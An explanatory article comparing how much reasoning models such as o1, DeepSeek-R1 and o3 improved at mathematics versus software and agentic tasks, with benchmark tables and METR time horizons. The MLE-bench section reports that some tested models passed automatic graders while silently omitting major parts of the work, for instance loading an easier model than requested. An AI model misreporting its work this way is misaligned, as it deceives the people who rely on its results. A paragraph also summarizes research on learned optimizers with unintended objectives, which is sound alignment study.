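# How much reasoning models improved at software and agentic tasks compared with mathematics

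## Reasoning models, agents and how a gain is measured

A language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A reasoning model is a language model that is trained further, by reinforcement learning, to write out a long stretch of working, called a chain of thought (CoT), before it answers or acts. OpenAI released o1, which made reasoning models famous, in 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025.

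Scores in competition mathematics jumped as soon as reasoning models appeared. Scores in software engineering, and in other work that requires many actions in a row, rose less at first but a great deal afterwards. It is hard to tell how much of the later rise comes from the written reasoning, because a new model that fixes more bugs usually differs from its predecessor in several ways at once.

### What reasoning training does

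Developers first give a model broad knowledge by training it on a huge body of text (pre-training), then adjust it so that people can use it. Asking such a model to think step by step helps somewhat, but Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, noted in a 2025 essay that models like the original GPT-4 got sharply diminishing returns from longer chains of thought. Reasoning training raised those returns by rewarding chains of thought that end in a result that can be checked and is correct.

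DeepSeek published its recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). In the purest version, R1-Zero, the model writes 16 answers to the same question. A program checks each one, comparing a mathematical result with the known answer or running code against test cases. A correct answer earns a reward, and so does putting the working between the required tags. Nobody grades the steps in between. The algorithm then scores each answer against its own group:

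$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, and training shifts the network's weights so that answers with a positive $A_i$ become more likely and the others less likely. The model therefore learns almost nothing from questions it always gets right or always gets wrong, and learns mainly from those it sometimes solves.

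Over 10,400 training steps, the model's answers grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, with more checking and backtracking, though DeepSeek had not instructed it to do this. The company credits the growth solely to the model's own adaptation. This slightly overstates the model's role, because DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, and both length and accuracy jumped at that point.

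At run time the trained habit appears as thinking, which is chain of thought in a separate channel that the user often cannot see. According to the blog post *What Is Reasoning*, the thinking is plain text between special markers, and a parser separates it from the answer. In GPT-OSS, a family of OpenAI models that anyone can run, one line in the instructions, such as "Reasoning: low", sets the reasoning effort (how much the model thinks), which the model learned to follow in training. One way to switch thinking off is to begin the model's reply with the marker that closes the thinking, so that the model continues as if it had already finished.

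### The agent's loop

An agent is a model that works in a loop, taking actions with tools and reading the results. The software that supplies the tools and runs the loop is called the harness, or scaffold. InfoQ (2026) describes the loop of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness puts the instructions and the user's request into a prompt and calls the model. If the output contains a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the call, the result and any reasoning to the prompt, and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a closing message. OpenAI notes in its own account of Codex that a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and the growing prompt can then exceed the amount of text the model can take in.

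OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) includes among its sample tasks a bug report for SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. Calling the function `kernS` on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)` causes a crash because the variable `kern` is used before it has a value. In a hypothetical run, an agent might first run the lines from the report to reproduce the crash. It might then search the code for `kernS`, print the function, find a path on which `kern` never gets a value, edit the file, run the failing lines again, and finish with the library's existing tests. A model that had to write the fix in one attempt, without seeing the file, would have to guess at the code.

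The loop also makes training harder. *DeepSeek-R1* could sample thousands of independent answers and check each one at the end. According to the essay *From Reasoning to Agentic Thinking*, when the model acts, every action has to wait for the result of the previous one, a test suite may take 5 to 30 seconds while expensive processors sit idle, and a run of 50 actions may earn a single reward that doesn't show which actions mattered. Epoch AI's essay forecast, on similar grounds, that reasoning models would become superhuman where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics, and would lag in most economically valuable work, where they are not. Software falls between the two, since tests make the final code easy to check but writing it takes many steps.

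### Where the serial work happens

Serial deliberation means computation in successive steps, each using the result of the last. In an agent it can happen in three places.

- **Across the layers of one forward pass.** A forward pass is one run of the input through the network's layers, and it yields one token. Each layer works on the output of the layer before, but the number of layers is fixed, so there is a limit to how much can happen in sequence before a token comes out.
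- **In written reasoning.** Every token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next pass. A chain of thought of a thousand tokens strings a thousand passes together, with the text as the memory between them.
- **Across the steps of the agent's loop.** The model issues a command, something happens outside the network, and the result comes back as new input. Only here does the model learn facts that neither its weights nor its prompt contained.

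Switching thinking off removes only part of a model's written reasoning. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (Gulati, 2025) reproduces the prompt of a minimal coding harness that requires a "THOUGHT" section and exactly one command in each reply, so a model with no thinking channel still writes some reasoning at every step. According to *What Is Reasoning*, some older models with thinking disabled even wrote their reasoning into the command line, sending it to a part of the operating system that discards whatever it receives.

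The switch also leaves the weights unchanged, so the model keeps whatever it learned in reasoning training about where to look for bugs or when to run a test. Even a separate model without reasoning training may not be a clean control, because developers can train other models on the chains of thought of reasoning models. Epoch AI's essay suggests this may have happened with the non-reasoning version of Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, because it scored so well in contest mathematics. This is plausible, but it is inferred from a score. To measure what the layers do alone, a tester needs a no-chain-of-thought (no-CoT) condition, in which the model must answer without writing any reasoning.

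Alignment researchers, who study how to keep AI systems to their designers' intentions, have had a reason to care about this division since before reasoning models existed. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on some objective it represents. It argues on theoretical grounds that training might produce a network that is itself an optimizer, with an objective different from the one its developers trained it on. Hubinger and colleagues expect that penalizing computation time would make learned optimizers less likely, and that building an explicit search procedure into the system might reduce the need for a learned one. Proposals in this spirit would restrict search and planning inside the network,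 and how much performance they sacrifice depends on where deliberation produces the gains. A network that does little internal planning might keep most of the gain in useful work if that gain comes mainly from acting and reading results, but it would lose much of it if the gain comes from long computation inside the network. Moving the deliberation outside the network would not fully solve the problem, because Hubinger and colleagues also expect the ability to save and reread intermediate results to favor learned optimizers, and a chain of thought gives a model that ability. They also expect that any optimizer that did arise under a time penalty would be more likely to pursue a stand-in for the intended goal that takes less computation.

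A headline gain therefore has to be separated into the effects of reasoning training, thinking at run time and acting over many steps. Comparing a model before and after reasoning training measures the first effect. Running the same trained model with thinking on and off, or at different settings, measures the second. Keeping the model fixed while changing the harness, or the number of steps it allows, measures the third. Published scores rarely come from comparisons that change only one of these at a time.

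### The two benchmarks

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination, or AIME, is a three-hour contest of 15 questions that the Mathematical Association of America, or MAA, sets for the best scorers in its earlier rounds. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and a program scores a model by comparing its final number with the right one. The first problem in 2025, from Art of Problem Solving's *2025 AIME I Problems/Problem 1*, is to find the sum of all integer bases $b > 9$ for which $17_b$ divides $97_b$. (Since $\frac{9b+7}{b+7} = 9 - \frac{56}{b+7}$, the number $b+7$ must divide 56, which leaves 21 and 49 and the answer 70.)

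As a benchmark, "AIME 2025" usually means both of that year's sittings, 30 problems in all, as in *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents. Each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. Leaked answers are a bigger worry. *MathArena* (2025), an evaluation of more than 50 models on contest mathematics, found that many models did better on AIME 2024 than their 2025 results would predict, often by 10 to 20%, which suggests that the older problems were in their training data.

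SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the text of the report and the whole codebase, and must produce a change to the code. It passes if hidden tests that failed before the change now succeed and tests that succeeded before still do. The tasks come from the larger SWE-bench (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), where the average codebase has 438,000 lines and the developers' own fix changes about 33 of them. Software developers hired by OpenAI removed unfair tasks and estimated how long the rest would take. They put 196 of the 500 at under 15 minutes and only 45 at over an hour, so the benchmark mostly tests finding and making small repairs in a large codebase.

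The harness has a large effect on the score. Jimenez and colleagues had models write the fix in one go from files that a search program had picked out, and the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the full set. On SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset, OpenAI noted that GPT-4 scored from 2.7% with an early harness of the same retrieval type to 28.3% with the best harness, a tenfold gain without reasoning training. Letting the model act and observe the results can't explain the whole gain, because harnesses differ in other ways too, but comparing two models in different harnesses can be very misleading. SWE-bench's maintainers now also keep a ranking in which every model works in the same minimal command-line environment.

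Scores near the top of SWE-bench Verified are unreliable. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently. At least 59.4% had material flaws, most often tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI judged these tasks, about 82 in all or 16% of the benchmark, extremely difficult or impossible to pass. Yet Vals AI, which tests models independently, listed Claude Opus 5 at 97% on its *SWE-bench Verified* page in September 2026. If both are right, the model passed most of those 82 tasks. Memorization is one likely explanation. Every leading model that OpenAI probed could reproduce some of the original fixes or task texts, and GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models, and Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed"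 on its own *SWE-bench Verified* page.

### Points, errors and log-odds

Suppose a new model raises the mathematics score from 20% to 80% and the software score from 60% to 70%. There are three common ways to state these gains.

| Hypothetical benchmark | Before | After | Percentage points | Errors removed | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 20% | 80% | 60 | 75% | 2.77 |
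| Software | 60% | 70% | 10 | 25% | 0.44 |

Percentage points are simple subtraction. Error reduction is the share of the earlier failures that have gone: mathematics went from 80 failures in a hundred to 20, software from 40 to 30. Log-odds need a definition. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that:

$$\text{log-odds}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

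In mathematics the odds rose from 0.25 to 4, a factor of 16, and $\ln 16 = 2.77$. In software they rose from 1.5 to 2.33, a factor of 1.56, and $\ln 1.56 = 0.44$. The gain in mathematics was larger on every measure, about six times as large in points and in log-odds but only three times as large in the share of errors removed.

The choice of measure can also change which field appears to have improved more. Suppose mathematics rises from 40% to 60% and software from 90% to 97%. Mathematics gains more points (20 against 7), but software removes a larger share of its errors (70% against 33%) and gains more in log-odds (1.28 against 0.81). Someone who wants to claim that reasoning models did little for software, or a lot, can often find a measure that supports the claim.

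Log-odds are the most defensible of the three measures for comparing gains from different starting levels, because they count a point gained at 95% for more than a point gained at 50%. They are also the least reliable near the top of the scale. On a 30-problem contest, going from 29 correct to 30 is an infinite gain in log-odds. On SWE-bench Verified, they give the most weight to the last few points, where flawed tests and memorized fixes have made scores unreliable. Error reduction has the same problems to a lesser degree. If 16% of software tasks were out of reach, the hypothetical model that went from 60% to 70% would have removed 10 of the 24 failures per 100 tasks that it could remove, or about 42%, rather than the 25% in the table.

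None of this puts mathematics problems and software tasks on one scale of difficulty. Two later measures are meant to do so. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. Epoch AI has used compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which pre-training compute would have to grow to match an improvement obtained another way.

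## OpenAI o1 and DeepSeek-R1 in mathematics and in software

OpenAI announced o1 on September 12, 2024, and compared it with GPT-4o, its general-purpose model at the time, which had no reasoning training. With one attempt at each AIME 2024 problem, GPT-4o scored 9.3% and o1 scored 74.4%, according to the results table in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). An early version, o1-preview, which ChatGPT users could try on the day of the announcement, scored 44.6%.

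When OpenAI sampled 64 answers to each AIME problem and took the most common one, GPT-4o's score rose only to 13.4%, while o1's rose from 74.4% to 83.3%. A model can correct its mistakes within one long chain of thought, but not across separately sampled answers. OpenAI also ran o1 at its highest compute setting, so the 74.4% reflects both reasoning training and a lot of thinking at run time. Charts in the announcement show AIME accuracy rising smoothly with the amount of either, but OpenAI gave no score for o1 without thinking.

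Scores in contest programming rose just as sharply. Codeforces is a website that hosts live programming contests and rates contestants much as chess federations rate players. OpenAI tested its models on simulated contests from after their training data ended, as described in its later paper *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). It rated GPT-4o at 808 (better than 11% of human competitors), o1-preview at 1,258 (62%) and o1 at 1,673 (89%). On this kind of scale, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, so o1's odds against any given opponent were about 145 times GPT-4o's.

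The software results are inconsistent. In the o1 system card, a safety report from December 2024, OpenAI (2024) reported scores on SWE-bench Verified of 41.3% for o1-preview and 40.9% for o1, which would mean the finished model was no better than the preview. Two months later, *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* put o1-preview 8.1 points above GPT-4o and o1 another 8.6 points above o1-preview, and attributed the o1 results to the same system card. DeepSeek, quoting OpenAI's official reports, lists 48.9% for the version of o1 dated December 17.

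The most likely explanation is that the card describes an earlier model. The blogger thezvi concluded in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that OpenAI had largely not tested o1 itself for the card. He reported that he asked OpenAI which parts applied to the full model and got no substantive reply. If 48.9% is right for o1, OpenAI's increments put GPT-4o at 32.2%. DeepSeek lists 38.8% for a GPT-4o version from May 2024. So o1 gained between 10 and 17 points on software, compared with 65 in mathematics.

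### How DeepSeek trained R1

R1 is better than o1 for studying why performance improved more in mathematics than in software. DeepSeek published the makeup of R1's training data and scores from each stage of training, while OpenAI published almost nothing about o1's training data.

For reinforcement learning, DeepSeek collected questions that a program could mark. These included 26,000 mathematics problems, from regional contests up to international olympiads, but no proofs, because they are hard to check automatically. DeepSeek also collected 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, 15,000 logic puzzles, 17,000 programming contest problems and 8,000 bug-fixing tasks from real GitHub issues. Each bug-fixing task came with a description of the problem, the faulty code and a set of failing tests. A summary table in *DeepSeek-R1* lists only 17,000 questions for all code together, so the total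 is uncertain, but either way bug fixing made up roughly a tenth of the questions.

Contest problems are convenient because tests for them are easy to generate. Codeforces does not publish its full test cases, so DeepSeek had an older model write programs that generate test inputs for 7,655 problems from Codeforces and AtCoder, another contest site. DeepSeek discarded any test that known-correct human solutions failed, then kept the tests that caught known-wrong solutions. Tests for repository bugs can't be generated this way, because each project has its own dependencies, test suite and definition of correct behavior.

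R1-Zero, the version from pure reinforcement learning, mixed languages in its chains of thought and was hard to read. DeepSeek therefore built R1 in four stages:

1. **Cold start.** DeepSeek took a few thousand correct solutions from R1-Zero, rewrote them in a conversational style with the help of human annotators, and trained the base model to imitate them. The result was Dev1.
2. **First reinforcement learning.** Dev1 went through the same kind of training as R1-Zero, with an added reward for staying in one language. This produced Dev2.
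3. **Imitation on a large scale.** DeepSeek sampled many solutions from the previous stage, kept the correct ones, and assembled about 600,000 reasoning examples. It added about 200,000 others, including program repair and front-end web development, and trained the base model on all of them to get Dev3.
4. **Second reinforcement learning.** DeepSeek ran another 1,700 steps on checkable questions, and in the last 400 it added general requests that a second model graded for helpfulness and harmlessness. The final model is R1.

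The table shows results on four benchmarks at each of these stages. DeepSeek-V3 is the ordinary chat version of the same base model. Aider-Polyglot is a code-editing benchmark. DeepSeek ran it with the model returning its changes as a diff, a list of lines to add and remove.

| Benchmark | V3 | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (%) | 39.2 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
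| Codeforces (rating) | 1,134 | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| SWE-bench Verified (%) | 42.0 | 43.2 | 39.6 | 44.6 | 45.6 | 49.2 |
| Aider-Polyglot (%) | 49.6 | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |

R1-Zero scores nearly twice as high as V3 in mathematics, almost the same on repository bugs, and much worse on Aider-Polyglot. Formatting probably explains part of the Aider-Polyglot gap. On a test of following instructions about the form of answers, R1-Zero scored 46.6% and V3 scored 86.1%, and a patch in the wrong format fails even if the idea behind it is good.

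### The gains side by side

For o1's software score, the table below uses the larger of the two possible gains, which favors software. Codeforces ratings are not success rates, so two of the three measures don't apply to them. For R1, LiveCodeBench provides a success rate on similar contest-style programming problems.

| Comparison | Benchmark | Before | After | Points | Errors removed | Gain in log-odds |
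|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o1 | AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 74.4% | 65.1 | 72% | 3.34 |
| GPT-4o to o1 | Codeforces | 808 | 1,673 | 865 (rating) | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-4o to o1 | SWE-bench Verified | 32.2% | 48.9% | 16.7 | 25% | 0.70 |
| V3 to R1 | AIME 2024 | 39.2% | 79.8% | 40.6 | 67% | 1.81 |
| V3 to R1 | LiveCodeBench | 36.2% | 65.9% | 29.7 | 47% | 1.23 |
| V3 to R1 | Codeforces | 1,134 | 2,029 | 895 (rating) | n/a | n/a |
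| V3 to R1 | SWE-bench Verified | 42.0% | 49.2% | 7.2 | 12% | 0.29 |

Both models gained more in mathematics than in software on every measure. In log-odds, the mathematics gain is nearly five times the software gain for o1 and six times for R1. With DeepSeek's higher baseline for GPT-4o, o1's software gain falls to 0.41 and its ratio rises to eight.

Broken test cases don't explain the gap. Even if the 16% of SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI later judged extremely difficult or impossible was out of reach for all these models, R1 would have removed only 17% of V3's avoidable failures, far below the 67% on AIME 2024. Leaked answers are a more serious worry for AIME 2024, but they don't explain the gap either. DeepSeek also tested on the 2024 Chinese high school olympiad, which took place after the base model's training data ended, and the score rose from 43.2% for V3 to 78.8% for R1.

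Scores on programming contests rose along with mathematics scores, but scores on repository work mostly did not. This does not fit well with the idea that reasoning models improved at coding in general. Contest problems and bug reports both call for code that a program tests, but R1's training improved contest results far more.

The same comparison includes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model without reasoning training. It scored 16.0% on AIME 2024 and had a Codeforces rating of 717, slightly below GPT-4o's. On SWE-bench Verified it scored 50.8%, the highest of the six models DeepSeek lists, including o1 and R1. Its advantage over GPT-4o in fixing repository bugs therefore didn't come from skill at contest problems, and that advantage was larger than the gain R1 got from reinforcement learning.

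### Was it the training?

DeepSeek says R1 shows no huge improvement over V3 in software engineering because "large-scale RL has not been applied extensively in software engineering tasks", where long evaluation times make reinforcement learning inefficient. R1 did get some training on software, through the 8,000 bug fixes. In another passage, DeepSeek gives a slightly different reason, that the amount of relevant training data was still very limited.

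Long evaluation times would have made training on software tasks inconvenient and more expensive, but they were hardly a serious obstacle for a company already using 512 high-end processors. DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers in each round of training and used them for 16 training steps, so R1-Zero's 10,400 steps took about 650 rounds. The whole run lasted about 198 hours on those processors, or roughly 18 minutes a round. If every question had been a repository bug whose tests took 5 to 30 seconds, checking one round would have needed 11 to 68 hours of computer time. To keep up, DeepSeek would have needed roughly 40 to 220 machines running tests continuously. This estimate fits DeepSeek's expectation that the next version would fix the problem by running the tests in parallel with the rest of the training.

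DeepSeek didn't test its explanation by training a second R1 on more software tasks, but the scores by training stage offer some indirect evidence. Between Dev2 and Dev3, the Aider-Polyglot score rose from 25.6% to 44.8%, which DeepSeek credits to the added software engineering data and general text. This suggests that the model improved at what it practiced. But SWE-bench Verified rose by only one point in the same stage, which is within the sampling error of about 2 points for each score on its 500 tasks.

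The second round of reinforcement learning added 3.6 points on SWE-bench Verified, half of R1's total advantage over V3. The gain would fit DeepSeek's explanation if some of those training questions were bug fixes. But the Codeforces rating rose by 283 points in the same stage, so the gain could equally have come from training on contest problems.

### Or was it the task?

The other explanation is that long deliberation helps less in repository work. An AIME problem contains everything needed to solve it, and so does a programming contest problem, apart from the hidden tests. A model can therefore make progress on either by thinking longer. On a set of 2024 mathematics contests, R1 used fewer than 7,000 thinking tokens on the easy problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. It averaged 8,793 and solved 61.8% of the problems, while GPT-4o averaged 711 tokens and solved 24.7%.

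A bug report leaves out most of what matters, because the answer depends on code that the model has to find. Many of the SWE-bench Verified tasks are also short, which leaves less room for long deliberation to pay off. (DeepSeek admits that R1 sometimes overthinks easy questions.)

OpenAI and DeepSeek both ran SWE-bench Verified in Agentless, an open-source harness that takes the model through a fixed sequence of finding the relevant code and writing a patch. The model doesn't decide what to look at next, and it can't run a command, read the error and try something else. OpenAI chose Agentless because o1 did not support code execution or file editing, and DeepSeek notes that R1 couldn't use tools. The scores measure how much reasoning training improved models that couldn't choose their own next steps, so they are a poor guide to how much it could improve an agent.

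o1's gain on practical programming also seems modest on tasks that don't require finding a bug in a large codebase. HackerRank Astra has 65 tasks in which the model builds features across several files, using common web frameworks such as React and Django. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, OpenAI reports that o1 completed 63.92% on the first attempt, 3.03 points more than o1-preview, which was 9.98 points ahead of GPT-4o. GPT-4o therefore completed about 51%, and o1's gain over it was 0.54 in log-odds, close to the SWE-bench figure. The result supports OpenAI's view that reasoning helps in industry work as well as in contests, but the gain was a small fraction of o1's gain on AIME.

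### Machine-learning engineering

The best early evidence on a task that requires acting over many steps comes from *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024). It uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a dataset. Agents get 24 hours and a graphics processor for each competition, and earn a medal if their submission would have placed high enough on the original human leaderboard.

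Chan and colleagues first tested GPT-4o with three harnesses. It won medals in 0.8% of attempts with MLAB, 4.4% with OpenHands and 8.7% with AIDE. MLAB and OpenHands often stopped early, sometimes within minutes, despite instructions to use the full day. AIDE, which was designed for Kaggle competitions, keeps prompting the model to improve its solution until time runs out or it has 500 candidates.

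MLE-bench also compared models using the same agent scaffold, AIDE. Claude 3.5 Sonnet won medals in 7.6% of attempts, GPT-4o in 8.7% and o1-preview in 16.9%, nearly double GPT-4o's rate. This comparison is cleaner than most because only the model changed. In log-odds, o1-preview's gain over GPT-4o is 0.76, a little over a third of its 2.06 gain on AIME 2024.

With AIDE, o1-preview produced a valid submission in 82.8% of attempts, compared with 54.9% for GPT-4o. Among valid submissions, o1-preview won medals about 20% of the time and GPT-4o about 16%. Roughly 60% of o1-preview's advantage therefore came from submitting valid work more often, and the rest from submitting better work. Chan and colleagues note that the agents didn't always use the tool they had for checking whether a submission was valid.

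Repeated attempts also help more in Kaggle competitions than in mathematics. With six attempts at each competition, GPT-4o won a medal in 17.0% of them, the same as o1-preview with one attempt. On AIME, 64 attempts barely helped GPT-4o. The two results are not strictly comparable, because a Kaggle competition counts as a success if any of the six attempts wins a medal, while an AIME problem counts only if the most common answer is right. Still, GPT-4o could evidently do much of what o1-preview did on these competitions, but less reliably.

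The o1 system card reports weaker results. With ten attempts, o1-preview won a medal in 37% of competitions, and the o1 models that OpenAI tested for the card did 10 to 13 percentage points worse. OpenAI also gave its models longer tasks, such as setting up a server that runs a particular language model. Some runs passed the automatic grader, but OpenAI read them and found that the models had left out major parts of the work without saying so, for instance by loading an easier model than the one requested.

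### Training with tools

OpenAI's models after o1 could run code while they reasoned, but its accounts conflict on whether o1 could too. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* describes o1 as trained to write and execute code, while the system card states that o1 does not support code execution. If o1 could run its programs in the simulated contests, part of its Codeforces gain came from running code and seeing the results. R1 gained 895 points without any tools, so most of the gain in contest programming doesn't depend on them.

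Running code does help, though. OpenAI continued o1's reinforcement learning on programming problems, with the model writing and running C++ programs, to prepare a version called o1-ioi for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for high school students. This version reached a Codeforces rating of 1,807. When OpenAI discarded every solution that failed the public example tests, the rating rose to 2,092. A more elaborate system, which grouped thousands of solutions by their outputs on generated tests and ranked the groups, raised it to 2,214. The model's weights were the same in all three cases, so the 407-point gain came entirely from sampling, testing and selecting solutions at run time.

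OpenAI's next model, o3, did not need these techniques. An early version reached a rating of 2,724, better than 99.8% of human competitors. On the olympiad problems, o1-ioi had scored 213 of 600 points in the live contest, with 50 submissions per problem. A later version of o3 scored 395.64 under the same limit, above the gold medal threshold of about 360. For each problem, OpenAI submitted the 50 of o3's 1,024 samples that had used the most computation.

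o3 learned to do some of the testing itself in its chains of thought. For problems whose answers are hard to check, it often writes a slow but simple second program, runs both programs on small random inputs, and compares the results. This strategy emerged during reinforcement learning and wasn't designed by OpenAI. The model still reasons step by step, but some of the steps run outside the network, on a computer that doesn't make arithmetic mistakes. By the public release in April 2025, OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* described models that search the web, run Python and edit images in the middle of their reasoning.

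Large gains in software came later, with o3. An early version of o3 scored 22.8 percentage points above o1 on SWE-bench Verified, or about 71.7% if o1 scored 48.9%. That is a gain of 0.97 in log-odds, more than o1 had gained over GPT-4o. OpenAI attributes the improvement to using much more compute to train o3, and concludes that better reasoning carries over from contests to real software.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. OpenAI did not publish what o3 trained on, so the extra compute may have gone into the kind of software tasks that DeepSeek had skipped. The paper also does not make clear whether o3 worked in Agentless like its predecessors or in a harness that let it run code. The result does count against the strongest version of the argument about the task, that repository work has little to gain from this kind of training. It fits DeepSeek's explanation better, since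 software scores rose once a developer used far more compute for reinforcement learning, but o3's 22.8-point gain could come from longer reasoning, from practice on software or from the ability to run a test and read the result.

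## METR's time horizons before and after reasoning models

OpenAI's o3 gained 22.8 points on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made up mostly of short fixes. METR tests whether models can also finish longer work, rating each task by how long it takes a skilled person. Its series covers models from GPT-2 in 2019 to recent ones, including the last leading models without reasoning training. In all but the shortest tasks, the model runs commands and reads the results, which o1 and R1 could not do in their SWE-bench tests.

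### How METR measures a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe the method. The original suite has 170 tasks:

- 97 tasks from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning problems that take people between a minute and 30 hours
- 7 tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, which METR rates at eight hours each
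- 66 tiny steps from a programmer's day that take between one and 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script from a list of four files

METR wrote the tiny steps to measure early models, which fail at nearly everything longer. In a typical 56-minute task, the model must write a Python script that converts data from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from example files.

To time the longer tasks, METR paid contractors with about five years of relevant experience on average. They worked in the same computing environment as the agents and earned bonuses for finishing and for speed. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary mean. Because METR leaves out failed attempts, a hard task that only the quickest people finished is rated too short, so Kwa and colleagues think they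 may have underestimated the length of the longest tasks. For 21 tasks without timings, they relied on researchers' estimates.

Each model then attempts each task about eight times in a harness that lets it run Python and command-line programs. A program scores the result, and METR turns the score into a success or a failure. Finally, METR fits a curve for each model:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\ln h - \ln t)\big)$$

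Here $t$ is the time a human takes to do the task, and the function $\sigma$ converts the expression inside it, the model's log-odds of success, into a probability. When $t = h$, the log-odds are zero and the chance of success is 50%, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The slope $\beta$ measures how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

### A worked example

On the original suite, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, or log-odds of $\ln 4 = 1.39$. The curve has to climb that far between 289 and 27 minutes, a ratio of 10.7:

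$$\beta = \frac{\ln 4}{\ln(289/27)} = \frac{1.39}{2.37} = 0.585$$

Halving the length of a task adds $0.585 \times \ln 2 = 0.41$ to the log-odds of success, which multiplies the odds by 1.5. The curve predicts 71% success at one hour, 60% at about 145 minutes, 50% at 289 minutes and 43% at eight hours.

A curve this shallow has an odd consequence. If a new model had odds of success 1.5 times as high on every task, so that it went from 50% to 60% on tasks of a given length, its horizon would double. A doubling is thus a smaller improvement than it sounds. On the same slope, o1's gain over GPT-4o on AIME 2024, 3.34 in log-odds, would be worth about eight doublings. (Contest problems don't belong on this curve, so the figure only illustrates the scale.)

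Shallow curves also make horizon estimates imprecise. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from about 1.8 to 21 hours. The 80% horizon is particularly sensitive to the method. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces values from METR's data file as of October 2026, gives the same model a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours and an 80% horizon of about 49 minutes on METR's newer suite. The 50% horizon is nearly the same as on the older suite, but the 80% horizon is almost twice as long. With the newer values, halving the task length adds 0.54 to the log-odds of success instead of 0.41.

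One of the main researchers behind the time horizon measure, writing for METR (2026), describes it as an amount of serial human labor and complains that many people overstate its precision. A five-hour horizon therefore does not mean that the model works alone for five hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times, not a thousand-hour task, because many people could share the work. A typical task of several hours is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem.

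A model may reliably complete some tasks at its 50% horizon and reliably fail others of the same length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The horizons side by side

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks and runs on different evaluation software. The table gives 50% horizons in minutes on both suites. A dash marks a model missing from METR's comparison of the two suites. The values for the newer suite predate a correction in March 2026.

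| Model | Release | Reasoning training | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | no | 9 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | no | 18 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | October 2024 | no | 29 | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | yes | 39 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | yes | 56 | 60 |
| o3 | April 2025 | yes | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | yes | 138 | 214 |
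| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | yes | 289 | 320 |

(Kwa and colleagues give o3 about 110 minutes in their paper. The difference is small compared with METR's interval of 48 to 165 minutes.)

o1's time horizon is a little more than four times GPT-4o's. On the HCAST tasks alone, average success rose from 30% for GPT-4o to 54% for o1, a gain of 1.01 in log-odds. That is more than o1 gained on SWE-bench Verified (between 0.41 and 0.70) but less than a third of its gain on AIME 2024. The large improvement in agentic work came over the following year, when the horizon grew more than sevenfold from o1 to Opus 4.5.

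At first sight, reasoning models broke away from the earlier trend. The original GPT-4, from March 2023, had a horizon of 5.4 minutes on the old suite. Nineteen months later, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model without reasoning training, reached 29 minutes, so the horizon had doubled about every eight months. From there to Opus 4.5 it grew tenfold in 13 months, doubling about every four months. Kwa and colleagues found that o3 lies further above the trend since 2019 than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006).

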